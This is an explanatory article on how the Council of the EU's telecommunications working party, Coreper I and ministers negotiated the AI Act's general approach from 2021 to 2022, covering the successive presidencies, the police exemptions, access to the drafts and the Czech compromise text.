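# The EU Telecommunications Council and the making of the AI Act

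## The Council bodies and the lawmaking procedure behind the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union regulation that sets common rules for AI systems on the EU market. It bans a few uses, permits "high-risk" systems (such as some used in hiring or policing) only if they meet listed requirements, and places few or no duties on most other AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it became law in 2024 after the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union agreed on a single text.

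Voters elect the Parliament's members directly. The Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. The similarly named European Council is a separate body that brings together heads of state or government. It sets the EU's general direction and does not pass laws.

### One Council in ten formations

The Council is legally a single body, but its membership changes with the subject. Farm ministers meet on agriculture, and finance ministers meet on taxation. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Council configurations* (2025) lists ten such formations. A decision by any of them is a decision of the whole Council.

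The Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council handles AI and meets in separate sessions depending on its agenda. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* page describes the telecommunications session as a meeting of ministers for communications, information technology and digitalisation, held at least twice a year. Since the presidency (the member state in the chair) changes every six months, each one can expect about one formal session to present a text to these ministers.

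The treaties did not require the proposal to go to the telecommunications ministers, but they already handled digital policy, and the Commission's digital department had written the text. The proposal rested mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which is the responsibility of the Competitiveness Council, and justice ministers could reasonably have claimed the parts about policing. In the Parliament, the internal market committee led the work, later jointly with the civil liberties committee. The Council of the EU's June 2021 progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), treats the allocation as routine: the telecommunications working party had begun its examination, and the telecommunications ministers would decide later.

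Governments send representatives with different portfolios to the Telecommunications Council. On 6 December 2022, according to the attendance list in the Council of the EU's *TTE (Telecommunications) Council* (2022), Germany sent its minister for digital and transport, Sweden its minister for public administration, Austria a state secretary from the finance ministry and Latvia one from the ministry for environmental protection and regional development. Nobody on that list had justice in their title. The Council of the EU's *List of Participants* (2025) for the meeting of 5 December 2025 includes three people who did, from Estonia, Croatia and Luxembourg, and France by then had a minister for artificial intelligence. These titles are a limited guide to which ministries shaped a country's position, because governments coordinate at home before the meeting and a justice ministry can contribute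 without attending.

### From the working party to the ministers

A proposal goes through two rounds of preparation before it reaches the ministers. The first takes place in the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, or WP TELECOM. Each member state has a delegation there, usually an attaché from its mission in Brussels, joined by specialists from the capital when the subject requires it. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Preparatory Bodies* (2026), important new technical proposals should, as a rule, go to an existing working party. The AI Act did, so the delegates who negotiated it also handled the rest of digital policy. The Council's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2025) for one day in December 2025, for example, lists the Commission's data strategy, followed by an article-by-article examination of a proposal on digital wallets for businesses.

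The country holding the presidency supplies the chair, and a different official speaks as that country's delegate. The *Handbook of the Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2018), issued by the Council's civil service, the General Secretariat, warns that chairs damage their authority if they present their own country's views. The working party receives the Commission's proposal with its impact assessment and examines the text article by article. It takes no final decisions and holds no votes, although the chair may poll delegations informally. Much of the work happens between meetings, when the chair talks to governments separately or asks for written comments. Under the Council's working methods, delegations that want a change should suggest specific wording, and those that share a view should write jointly. The presidency then uses these discussions and comments to redraft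 the proposal as a compromise text, which the working party examines in the same way.

Points on which the delegations agree rarely need to go further. Institutional problems, the hardest political disputes and questions that cut across policy fields go up to the next level when the presidency decides.

That next level is Coreper, whose name abbreviates the French for Committee of Permanent Representatives. Permanent representatives are the member states' ambassadors to the EU. The committee meets in two parts. The ambassadors themselves sit in the more senior part, Coreper II, which prepares the Councils for general affairs, foreign affairs, economic and financial affairs, and justice and home affairs, according to EU Monitor's *Permanent Representatives Committee II (COREPER II)*. Their deputies sit in Coreper I and prepare the other six, including telecommunications. The AI Act's clauses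 on police use of AI therefore went through Coreper I, which does not normally work for justice ministers.

The deputies in Coreper I can negotiate on behalf of their governments and usually meet at least once a week, with the presidency's deputy in the chair, according to the Council of the EU's *Coreper I* page. Their closest aides meet beforehand, as the Mertens group, to get a first idea of where each country stands. The deputies are generalists with very full agendas. The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agenda* (2022) for 16 and 18 November 2022 listed the AI Act alongside car emissions, waste batteries, pesticides, long-term care and sports facilities. Under those conditions the deputies do not renegotiate a regulation line by line, so Coreper I works best with a short list of open points and a proposed solution to each.

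The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009) requires Coreper to try to reach agreement at its own level. If it succeeds, the text can go to ministers as an "A item", for approval without discussion, while "B items" are for debate. An A item normally comes off the agenda if a minister or the Commission asks. This safeguard matters because Coreper cannot adopt the Council's position itself. According to EU Monitor's *Permanent Representatives Committee (PRC)*, the Council can call any Coreper agreement into question and alone has the power to decide.

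The ministers sit at the top. The presidency's minister chairs their meetings, and the responsible European Commissioner attends. They receive Coreper's text with a covering note and can adopt it, change it, or send it back down. They must deliberate on draft laws in public. A minister who cannot come may send someone else, and on 6 December 2022 six countries (Denmark, Greece, Spain, Italy, Luxembourg and Hungary) sent their deputy permanent representatives, who are the members of Coreper I. A deputy can speak for the government, but an absent minister can pass the vote only to another member of the Council, and no member may act for more than one colleague.

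### The ordinary legislative procedure

The Commission based its proposal on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the draft that Coreper I sent to ministers in November 2022, gives the reason for using it. Some member states were already exploring national AI rules, and diverging rules would split the market. Article 16 covers the protection of personal data. It supports only a narrow part of the Act, chiefly the restrictions on police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, meaning systems that recognise people at a distance as they pass through a public place. Protocols to the treaties exempt Denmark, and in some cases Ireland, from Article 16 rules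 about police work. Otherwise, the double basis caused no procedural trouble, because both articles prescribe the ordinary legislative procedure of Article 294.

That procedure allows up to three readings:

1. The Commission sends its proposal to the Parliament and the Council. The Parliament adopts its position first. If the Council approves that position, the law passes; if not, the Council adopts a position of its own and sends it back. This stage has no deadline.
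2. The Parliament then has three months. If it approves the Council's position or takes no decision, the law passes as the Council wrote it. A majority of all its members can reject the text, which kills the proposal, or amend it. The Council has three months to accept the amendments.
3. If the Council does not accept them all, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side has six weeks to find a joint text, which both institutions must then approve.

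Like most EU laws, the AI Act passed at first reading. In this process, the Parliament, the Council presidency and the Commission negotiate the text in informal meetings called trilogues. The Parliament then adopts the agreed text as its first-reading position, and the Council approves it unchanged.

### Where a general approach fits

Article 294 gives the Council no formal role until the Parliament has voted. If the 27 governments had waited for that vote, they would have done nothing for two years and then started negotiating among themselves just as the Parliament was ready to talk. A general approach avoids this delay because the ministers agree on a full text of the law as they would like it before the Parliament votes. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022) uses the term as a synonym for a negotiating mandate.

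The treaties do not mention the general approach. It does not make law or bind the Parliament, and it is not the "position at first reading" of Article 294, so the Council can still change its mind. Its force is political, because the presidency negotiates from that text and must return to the member states, normally in Coreper, for a revised mandate before conceding anything important. A mandate does not have to come from ministers. The General Secretariat of the Council distinguishes mandates at Coreper level from those at Council level, which include general approaches. Sending a file to ministers takes longer but commits governments more visibly.

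A drawback of going first is that the Council's text stays as it was on the day of the meeting, while the Parliament can take later events into account when it writes its own.

### Majorities and blocking minorities

Under the ordinary legislative procedure the Council normally decides by qualified majority. At least 55% of the member states must vote in favour, which means 15 of 27, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council updates the population figures every January from Eurostat data. An abstention works in practice as a vote against, because only votes in favour count towards the two thresholds.

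Thirteen states of any size can therefore stop a text, since only 14 remain. A smaller group can also stop it if it represents more than 35% of the population and, as the treaty requires, includes at least four states.

Under this condition, three large countries that oppose a text need a fourth, of any size, to block it. On the official figures for 2022, Germany, France and Italy had roughly 19%, 15% and 13% of the EU's population, about 47% together. If they vote against a text and the other 24 countries vote for it, the supporters represent only about 53% of the population, well short of the required 65%. The text still passes, because the treaty deems the qualified majority reached when there are only three opponents. If Malta, with about 0.1% of the population, also votes against it, the text fails.

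Under Article 293 TFEU, the Council can amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's will only by unanimity, though abstentions do not prevent it. The Commission may alter its own proposal at any time until the Council has acted, and if it accepts the changes, a qualified majority is enough. The rule applies to the Council's formal position at first reading. At second reading, the Council also needs unanimity to approve any Parliament amendment on which the Commission has given a negative opinion. Neither requirement applies in conciliation. A general approach comes before any of these formal steps, so governments can agree one while the Commission still has objections. If the Commission still objects after the trilogues, a single government's vote against can block the final text, which gives the Commission leverage in those talks.

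### The presidency

Seven presidencies handled the AI Act between the proposal and its adoption.

| Presidency | Term |
|---|---|
| Portugal | January to June 2021 |
| Slovenia | July to December 2021 |
| France | January to June 2022 |
| Czechia | July to December 2022 |
| Sweden | January to June 2023 |
| Spain | July to December 2023 |
| Belgium | January to June 2024 |

Much of a presidency's power comes from controlling the Council's schedule and agenda. It sets the dates of Council meetings seven months before its term begins and draws up each provisional agenda, which must go out at least 14 days before the meeting. Other governments and the Commission can add items if they ask in time, but adding one at the meeting requires unanimity. The presidency also decides when to call a vote, although a majority of members can force one. Unless the matter is urgent, a draft law comes off the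 agenda if Coreper has not finished with it by the end of the calendar week two weeks before the Council meets.

The presidency's other source of power is that it drafts the text. Delegations comment on its draft, and a government that wants different wording has to persuade the chair or find allies. The General Secretariat of the Council states in its handbook that the presidency is neutral "by definition" and may favour neither its own preferences nor those of any other state. The Secretariat also concedes that a chair who offers compromises to break a deadlock inevitably makes political choices.

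## Examining the proposal in the working party, April 2021 to June 2022

The working party started on the proposal on 22 April 2021, the day after the Commission published it, when Commission officials gave delegations an overview. On 6 May the officials presented the impact assessment, the study in which the Commission justifies its choice of policy. Over the next fourteen months, under three presidencies, the working party took the proposal through its usual cycle of questions, written comments and redrafts.

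### Portugal's first ten weeks

According to the Portuguese presidency's progress report, delegations broadly supported the Commission's aim and method. Three more meetings in May and June covered the requirements for high-risk systems, the transparency duties and the definition of an AI system. On 8 June the presidency and the Commission also held a workshop on why the law should cover all sectors, how it would fit with existing rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and what technical standards would add. Many delegations found the high-risk requirements vague. The Commission replied that EU product law worked this way, with standards supplying the detail later.

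The definition of AI caused more trouble. The proposal relied partly on a list of techniques in Annex I, and some delegations thought this might be too broad because it could cover traditional software that nobody meant to regulate. One delegation asked whether there was any precedent for putting part of a definition in an annex that the Commission could amend by itself. The Commission pointed to its proposal on crypto-assets, which was also not yet law. Governments kept arguing about the definition until the Czech presidency narrowed it in late 2022.

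Portugal did not try to redraft the proposal. Delegations had sent very little in writing, and most said that a technical proposal affecting so many sectors would take time to assess at home.

### Slovenia's partial compromise

Slovenia held eight working party meetings on the proposal between 6 July and 16 November 2021, and by the end the Commission had presented every article. Over the same period, five online workshops each repeated the agenda of an earlier meeting so that specialists in the capitals could put their own questions to the Commission.

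The telecommunications ministers held their first detailed debate in October, by video. The Council of the EU's meeting page, *Informal video conference of telecommunications ministers, 14 October 2021* (2021), gives the date as 14 October, while the Slovenian progress report gives 15 October. The informal meeting could not take decisions but was meant to guide the officials. Boštjan Koritnik, the Slovenian minister in the chair, reported clear support for one comprehensive law that could serve as a global model, as the GDPR had. Ministers wanted more work on the scope, the definitions and the rules for police. They also asked for technically feasible requirements, a light governance structure and as little burden as possible on small companies, while several stressed effective enforcement and human oversight. Apart from the firm instruction to keep a single law for all sectors, this guidance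 left the working party plenty of room, since almost any redraft could be justified by some part of it.

In October the presidency also asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 of the 27 replied. It then redrafted only Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, which contained the scope, the definitions, the banned practices and the list of high-risk uses. Delegations saw this partial compromise on 30 November.

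The Slovenian presidency's progress report lists the main changes to the proposal. The Commission's ban on social scoring by public authorities now covered private companies too, and the ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people now covered those made vulnerable by their social or economic situation. Slovenia also added digital infrastructure and environmental protection to the high-risk list. The Council's final position kept all of these changes except the addition of environmental protection. The Slovenian draft also made first attempts to exclude national security and to deal with general-purpose AI, and the Czech presidency later reworked both.

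### France redrafts the rest

France took over the presidency in January 2022. Governments had already commented on Articles 8 to 29 under the Slovenian presidency, and most sent their views on the remaining articles by the end of January. The French presidency used these comments to draft a series of partial texts covering Articles 8 to 85. The working party discussed them at nine meetings between 18 January and 17 May, and at a separate meeting on police matters.

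The Commission had proposed a rule on data quality that required the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". Delegations objected that hardly any data set could meet this standard, and Slovenia recorded the objection in its November report, although it had not reached that article. In response, the French presidency of the Council added the words "to the best extent possible" in its draft of 13 January 2022, which delegations discussed five days later. In June the presidency added an explanation of the phrase to the recitals, the paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons.

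Most of the French changes listed in the Council of the EU's progress report of May 2022 made the law easier to comply with:

- Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, had to deal only with risks that they could reasonably reduce through design or information.
- The smallest companies no longer needed a quality management system, which had been one of their main costs.
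- Small companies and start-ups faced lower fines.
- Companies could test systems in real-world conditions, under specific conditions even without direct supervision by an authority.

The presidency said it was balancing security and fundamental rights against growth and innovation. It strengthened the AI Board, an advisory body of national representatives, and added independent experts to it, but the changes to companies' duties mostly favoured growth and innovation.

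The French presidency had apparently hoped for more than a progress report. In April, the German internet industry association eco reported in *Highlights from the Past Weeks* that the presidency wanted ministers to adopt a "general direction" on 3 June, presumably the general approach. Ministers supported the proposal's main objectives that day and took note of the progress report, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 3 June 2022* (2022).

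Progress reports rarely identify the "some delegations" or "many delegations" they mention, so national papers help show who wanted what. In *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Adriaansens (2022), told her parliament two weeks before the meeting that a Council agreement by the end of the year was ambitious but possible. Her government accepted a broad definition of AI as long as the high-risk category was sharply drawn, whereas others still thought the definition too wide. It also wanted organisations that use high-risk systems to register them in the planned EU database. The Commission had put that duty only on providers, but the Dutch argued that the public should be able to see where government bodies used such systems. The Council's final text includes a version of this duty for certain public authorities, though the Netherlands may not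 have been the only country asking for it.

The presidency combined all the partial texts in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 15 June, and presented the combined text to the working party on 17 June. In this text, the presidency withdrew one of its earlier changes, which would have created a new legal basis for collecting personal data, because a court might have found the change incompatible with the GDPR.

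This was the first complete Council version of the law, but governments still disagreed about the definition of AI and which systems should be classed as high-risk. Some thought enforcement by 27 national systems was too decentralised for a market that operates online. Others wanted tighter limits on the Commission's power to amend the annexes. The rules for police and the overlap with data protection and product law also needed more work.

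### How justice and interior ministries took part

Justice and interior ministers did not lead on the proposal, but interior ministers began discussing it on 8 June 2021, within seven weeks of its publication and on the same day as the Portuguese workshop. According to the Council of the EU's *Justice and Home Affairs Council, 7-8 June 2021* (2021), they wanted police to have the legal certainty to keep using new tools against crime, with full protection of fundamental rights. In July they called for a more detailed assessment of the proposal's effects on police work.

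Justice ministers had a different concern. A presidency paper quoted in Statewatch's *Justice sector and high-risk systems* records that they supported the initiative but wanted more work on which uses of AI in the justice system should count as high-risk. (Statewatch is a civil liberties organisation that often publishes Council papers.)

The Slovenian presidency responded with an online workshop on 30 September for telecommunications officials and experts on policing and internal security. According to the invitation, the Council of the EU's *The proposed AI Regulation* (2021), the workshop was held then because security officials wanted to understand the proposal before governments settled their national positions. The invitation also lists questions from member states, many of them practical. They asked which police force would be the "provider" with legal duties if one retrained a tool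 built by another, whether software that police wrote for their own use would need the CE mark that manufacturers put on products, and whether an entry in the public database could give away an investigation. Police also asked whether private companies were freer to use live facial recognition under the GDPR than police would be under the Act.

Besides the requests for more freedom, there were questions about how the law would prevent biased results and protect the right to a remedy in court, and whether countries could set stricter rules of their own.

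France went further and reworked the police provisions across the whole draft. It presented the changes on 7 April 2022 at a working party meeting held jointly with justice and home affairs experts. The telecommunications working party thus kept control of the text, but those with the most at stake in these provisions were present when it discussed them.

The later drafts address several of the questions from September. France, for example, limited the information about police systems that would go into the database and strengthened the rules on confidentiality. It is harder to say how much of this came from the workshop and how much from interior ministries influencing their governments' positions.

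### What changed for police

The Commission had proposed to ban police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for victims of crime such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of serious crimes. Each use would normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

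Slovenia widened the exceptions, in wording that appears in Statewatch's *Council aims to simplify use of mass biometric surveillance by law enforcement*. They now also covered threats to health and critical infrastructure, and a threat no longer had to be imminent. Police could search for convicted offenders as well as suspects, and other bodies could operate the systems on behalf of the police. In its progress report, Slovenia described the permitted purposes and the authorisation process as "extended".

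The French changes mostly concerned how police could use other AI systems. A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before anyone uses it. In particularly urgent cases, police could now use a system that had not passed and ask for authorisation afterwards. Police also no longer had to tell people about emotion recognition where the law allowed its use in a criminal investigation. France redrafted the biometric definitions to separate systems that pick a person out of many from those that only verify a claimed identity, for example to unlock a device. The June text added explanations of the use of real-time systems for identity checks by police, immigration and asylum authorities.

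The definitions kept changing under the Czech presidency. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council clarifies certain concepts* reported that the October 2022 draft brought back the word "remote" in "remote biometric identification". The word distinguishes scanning a crowd from taking the fingerprints of someone at a police station.

In the final text of November 2022 the ban and its exceptions were still there. The Council of the EU's covering note presents the change to the exceptions as a clarification, a milder term than the one Slovenia had used a year earlier. The high-risk list had lost three uses important to police and border authorities:

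- crime analytics, which searches large data sets for patterns, and which Slovenia had already removed
- the detection of deepfakes by police, which Slovenia had only narrowed
- checks on whether travel documents are genuine

That list would no longer subject systems for these purposes to the high-risk requirements. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, concluded that the Council had exempted police and migration authorities from requirements for high-risk systems and weakened the biometric ban. The drafts largely support this, although they did not exempt police entirely. Many police uses stayed on the list, and the Council attached safeguards to the added flexibility.

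Some governments would have preferred to take police out of the Act. Participants at the September workshop had discussed whether police needed a separate legal framework, or at least their own title in the regulation, and some delegations wanted the same for migration, asylum and financial investigation authorities. The French progress report records that the "vast majority" supported a single, horizontal law, as ministers had in October. It does not give their reasons, but a few are easy to see. A separate law would have needed a new proposal and a second negotiation. It would also probably have rested on the treaty rules for police cooperation, so it might not have applied in Denmark and Ireland, which have opt-outs. The presidencies were also already giving police much of the flexibility they had asked for.

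### Access to the drafts

The presidencies marked their drafts and progress reports LIMITE, which restricts them to officials in the governments and EU institutions. The Council does not publish such papers automatically, so members of the public have to request them. Critics objected that people outside government could follow the making of an important law only through leaks, or not at all. Lowet, writing about the EU institutions more generally, complains that the Council often refuses requests for working party papers or releases them heavily redacted.

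Drafts of the AI Act became public quickly. Statewatch reported on the Slovenian text on 29 November 2021, the day it went to delegations and the day before it was presented to the working party. Statewatch (2022) published the French draft of Articles 8 to 15 on 28 January, ten days after delegations had discussed it. Documents also came out through official routes. Austria's parliament registered the Slovenian draft on 3 December, and Statewatch obtained other papers, including Commission presentations, by requesting them from the Council of the EU. In one round, 18 governments commented, but the comments of only five (Portugal, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Slovakia) became public, so it was much easier to find out how the text had changed than who had asked for the change.

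The Council has defended its practice in a court case about a different law. In October 2020 Emilio De Capitani, a transparency campaigner, asked the Council for papers from its company law working party about tax transparency for multinational companies. It released seven and withheld seven. According to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *De Capitani v Council* (2023), the Council argued that the subject was politically sensitive, that the negotiations were difficult, and that the papers did not necessarily show governments' final positions. It also argued that publication would damage the trust that lets delegations speak frankly, and would make agreement less likely.

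This argument has some merit, because a government that has publicly committed itself to a position may find it harder to give way, and the working party depends on governments giving way. But on 25 January 2023 the General Court annulled the refusal. It did not rule out that disclosure could cause serious harm, but held that the Council had to show how disclosing these particular papers would do so, and had not. The court reasoned that the public can understand that a draft will change, and that difficult negotiations are a feature of any legislation. It also held that lawmakers must answer to the public, and found no evidence of outside pressure beyond what any legislator should expect.

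The papers withheld in De Capitani's case were notes from the presidency and tables of amendments proposed by member states, much like the papers for the AI Act. The court's reasoning therefore applies to AI Act drafts too, but it does not give the public an unconditional right to them, because the court rejected his broader argument that the Council can never withhold legislative papers to protect its decision-making. The court ruled seven weeks after ministers had adopted their position on the AI Act, too late to affect how the Council had handled the drafts.

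The Council released the seven papers in June 2021, after it had agreed the law with the Parliament, and the court held that this was too late for the public debate De Capitani wanted. A judgment of October 2025 leaves much of this problem in place. According to Agence Europe's *EU General Court upholds Council's decision not to publish directly legislative documents*, the court again annulled a refusal to release papers, this time on asylum and migration, but did not require the Council to publish such papers directly. People still have to request them, and the EU's access rules give an institution 15 working days to reply, but the working party discussed the first French draft of the AI Act five days after its date.

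## How the Czech presidency built the compromise text, July to November 2022

On 17 June 2022, two weeks before Czechia took over the presidency and the same day France presented its combined text, the incoming presidency sent the working party a short paper on four disputes: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. The Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) set out numbered choices for each. Delegations had to name their preferences on 5 July and could combine options. The presidency wanted a general approach in December.

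Earlier progress reports had recorded what "some" or "many" delegations disliked. With the numbered options, governments had to choose between specific solutions, so the presidency could see which had the most support. It put the most popular ones into its next draft, according to a Council of the EU note from September. The note does not give the number of governments that supported each option.

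The Czech presidency treated the French presidency's text as the first compromise and numbered its own drafts from two. The working party discussed the second text on 20 July, and governments had until 2 September to comment on all of it. The Council of the EU gave them a table with columns for the text, drafting suggestions and comments. The presidency split discussion of the third text between meetings on 22 and 29 September. Delegations discussed the fourth on 25 October and returned to it on 8 November.

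The presidency asked delegations for less feedback each time. In September it asked for their "strongest points", and in October only for "outstanding issues". It also talked to governments one by one before writing the fourth text.

In September, the presidency replaced some of the new wording with language that governments had already accepted elsewhere. It took rules on bodies that certify AI systems from the EU's medical devices law, and a description of the average person from consumer law. It replaced "digital sovereignty" with "open strategic autonomy" because the Council had approved that phrase in April. Familiar wording gave delegations less to argue about, but it could not settle the four disputes in the options paper.

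### The definition of AI

Governments had complained since 2021 that the definition might cover ordinary software. The presidency offered them four versions:

- the Commission's original
- the French text, which mentioned learning, reasoning and modelling
- a definition limited to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches
- a definition limited to machine learning alone

Under the final text, an AI system must operate with "elements of autonomy" and use machine learning, "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", or both to infer how to achieve a set of objectives. Machine learning systems learn from data. Logic- and knowledge-based systems usually combine knowledge that human experts have encoded with an "inference engine" that draws new conclusions from it.

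The recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A payroll program that applies a tax table is therefore not AI, but a medical program that infers a diagnosis from encoded expertise probably is. Both depend on rules that people wrote, so the difference is whether the system infers anything from them, which may be hard to judge in practice.

The definition was also broader than it looked. The third category in the Commission's Annex I list of techniques covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. The Council dropped this category, but in its recitals it still classed many of the same methods as machine learning, including logistic regression, a standard statistical technique.

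The dispute was also about who could change the definition. The Commission had wanted to update Annex I by delegated act, a kind of rule that it adopts itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The presidency deleted both the annex and this power. Instead, the Commission could adopt implementing acts to specify the technical elements of the two approaches, but adding a third approach would require a new law. National representatives vote on implementing acts in a committee, and the Parliament has no veto.

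This gave governments more control over the Commission but reduced the Parliament's influence. In September the presidency similarly limited the Commission's discretion to write technical specifications for high-risk and general-purpose systems.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III listed the uses that would make a system high-risk. The final text deleted three of the uses in the Commission's proposal, all by police or border authorities, and added two: critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance.

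The list of high-risk uses changed several times. *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk*, a July article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that the second text had removed environmental protection, pollution control, deepfake detection and biometric categorisation. Insurance was also removed at some point, since the Council of the EU describes the October text as reinserting it. According to the news site PYMNTS, the presidency adjusted the insurance entry again just before sending the text to Coreper.

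Both additions are fairly narrow. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing, but exempts small insurers using their own systems for their own products. The infrastructure entry covers only safety components, such as a system controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

Some governments thought that even a well-drafted list would include harmless systems. The options paper suggested two ways to exclude them. Under the first, providers would assess their own systems against general criteria for significant risk. Under the second, a system that made a decision automatically would always be high-risk, while one that only informed a human decision would be high-risk if its output could lead to a significant risk.

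The Czech drafts developed the second idea into a test of whether the output is "purely accessory". In the final text, a system on the list is high-risk unless its output is purely accessory to the relevant action or decision, and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This reversed the default for systems that inform human decisions, which the June option had treated as high-risk only if someone could point to a significant risk.

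Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to translate job applications so that a recruiter can read them. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, and the relevant decision is whom to interview. The tool would probably be exempt, because the recruiter still decides on the basis of what the applicants wrote, and the recitals give translation "for informative purposes" as an example of accessory output.

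The other tool scores the applicants and recommends twenty for interview. Scoring people on their personal data in this way is profiling, which under the recitals should not typically count as accessory. The tool would therefore be high-risk even though the recruiter can ignore its scores.

Other cases are less clear. If an asylum officer uses the same translation tool and doubts a claimant's story because two translated statements differ, the translation may decide the case. The recitals treat output of "negligible or minor relevance" as accessory and output with "a high degree of importance" as high-risk, but do not cover output in between. The Commission was to clarify the test through an implementing act within a year of the law's entry into force.

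Governments also agreed to let the Commission keep its power to add uses to Annex III by delegated act, and extended that power to deletions. The Commission could add a use only if it fell within the eight areas already on the list and was at least as risky as the existing uses. It could delete a use that no longer posed a significant risk, as long as the overall level of protection under EU law did not fall.

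### Enforcement

Some governments doubted that national authorities had the staff and expertise to enforce the law online. The presidency's options were to keep national enforcement as it was, give the authorities more technical support, strengthen the AI Board, or let the Commission investigate and enforce the law itself in exceptional cases. The paper warned that enforcement by the Commission would require money and procedural safeguards, and could apply only to systems on the Annex III list.

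The final text kept enforcement national but added more support and a stronger Board. It required the Commission to designate at least one EU testing facility to give independent technical advice to the Board and national authorities, and to create a central pool of experts if the Board asked for one. Until October, the draft had only allowed the Commission to create the pool. In June the presidency had also suggested an emergency procedure through which three governments could ask the Commission to fast-track this help, but the Council of the EU does not mention one in its summary of the final text.

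The Commission had proposed to chair the Board. In the Council's version, a national representative chaired it, and the Commission attended without a vote and provided administrative support. The Board could issue opinions on its own initiative and help national authorities with cross-border investigations if those authorities agreed. It had to set up a permanent group for companies, civil society, researchers and others affected by the law. Its role remained advisory, so it could not order a national authority to act.

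The Commission kept the power to settle disputes between countries. If one country restricted an AI system and another objected, or the Commission thought the restriction broke EU law, the Commission would decide whether it was justified. It normally had nine months, or 60 days if the case involved a banned practice. If it approved the restriction, every country had to act against the system; otherwise, the first country had to withdraw the restriction. This power would not help when no authority had acted, a situation that direct enforcement by the Commission could have addressed.

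### National security

The options paper reports that a "vast majority" of governments wanted to exclude national security explicitly. The remaining question was how to word the exclusion. The presidency offered four versions, and the final text went further than any of them:

| Version | Systems excluded from the Act | Must the purpose be exclusive? |
|---|---|---|
| Option 0 (French text) | Developed or used for military or national security purposes | Yes |
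| Option 1 | As in option 0 | No |
| Option 2 | Placed on the market or put into service for these purposes | Yes |
| Option 3 | As in option 2 | No |
| Final Article 2(3) | As in option 3, plus systems merely used for these purposes; also covers defence and any other activity outside the scope of EU law | No, but excluded only "if and insofar" as they serve these activities |

The final wording is based on option 3, to which the presidency added the use of a system in October. It applies whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity. It also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used in the EU for these purposes.

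The presidency had warned in June that deleting "exclusively" could make it unclear which systems were excluded. The final text addresses this by treating each purpose separately. If a company sells the same facial recognition system to the police and to an intelligence service, the company must comply with the Act because the Act covers police work. The intelligence service can still use the system for national security without being covered. If the service later lends a system of its own to the police, the police must make sure that the system complies.

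This solves the problem of systems with two purposes, but much depends on where national security ends and police work begins. The recitals place "public security" on the police side without defining either term. They also describe national security as the sole responsibility of member states, which a government could use to argue for a broad exemption.

### General-purpose AI

The options paper left out general-purpose AI, although three presidencies in a row rewrote the rules for it. The Commission's proposal classified systems by their intended purpose, which does not work well for a system that can translate, answer questions and generate images. One company might build such a system with no high-risk use in mind, and another might then adapt it to sort job applications.

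Slovenia's draft of November 2021 put the responsibility on the second company. Selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring it under the Act. Whoever gave the system a purpose covered by the Act became its provider and took on all the legal duties. This rule was simple and protected the original developers, but the second company might know little about the training data and be unable to correct faults in the underlying system.

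In May 2022 France moved part of the responsibility back to the developer. If others might use a general-purpose system for high-risk purposes, the developer had to meet some of the high-risk requirements directly.

The Czech presidency kept this principle but postponed the details. In the third text, presented on 29 September, the requirements no longer applied directly. The Commission would carry out an impact assessment and then adopt an implementing act adapting them to general-purpose systems. The final text gave it 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt the implementing act. Until that act applied, developers of general-purpose systems would not have to meet the high-risk requirements, but they would have to give companies building high-risk systems on top of theirs the information needed to comply.

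These requirements had two main exemptions. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt unless they had larger partners or owners. A developer was also exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions, but it had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A developer that learned of misuse had to take proportionate measures to stop it. An earlier draft had tied this duty to "statistically significant trends" of misuse, but the presidency removed that condition in September.

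In the covering note to ministers, the Council of the EU said that an implementing act would let member states "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. They would have the final say in the sense that a qualified majority of governments can reject the Commission's draft in committee. But governments that dislike the draft may not be able to stop it without such a majority.

There was a practical argument for the delay. Governments had only a few weeks left to agree on a text, and the technology was changing quickly. They could settle the principle that developers had duties and leave the technical work for later. But this meant that nobody yet knew what the duties would be, including the companies that would have to comply, and that the Parliament would have no vote on them.

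### Coreper on 18 November

The presidency sent out its final text on Friday 11 November, according to *AI Act* (2022), from the news service Table.Media. A week later, the deputy permanent representatives in Coreper I unanimously agreed to send it to the telecommunications ministers unchanged. Germany supported the text but asked for some improvements in the later negotiations.

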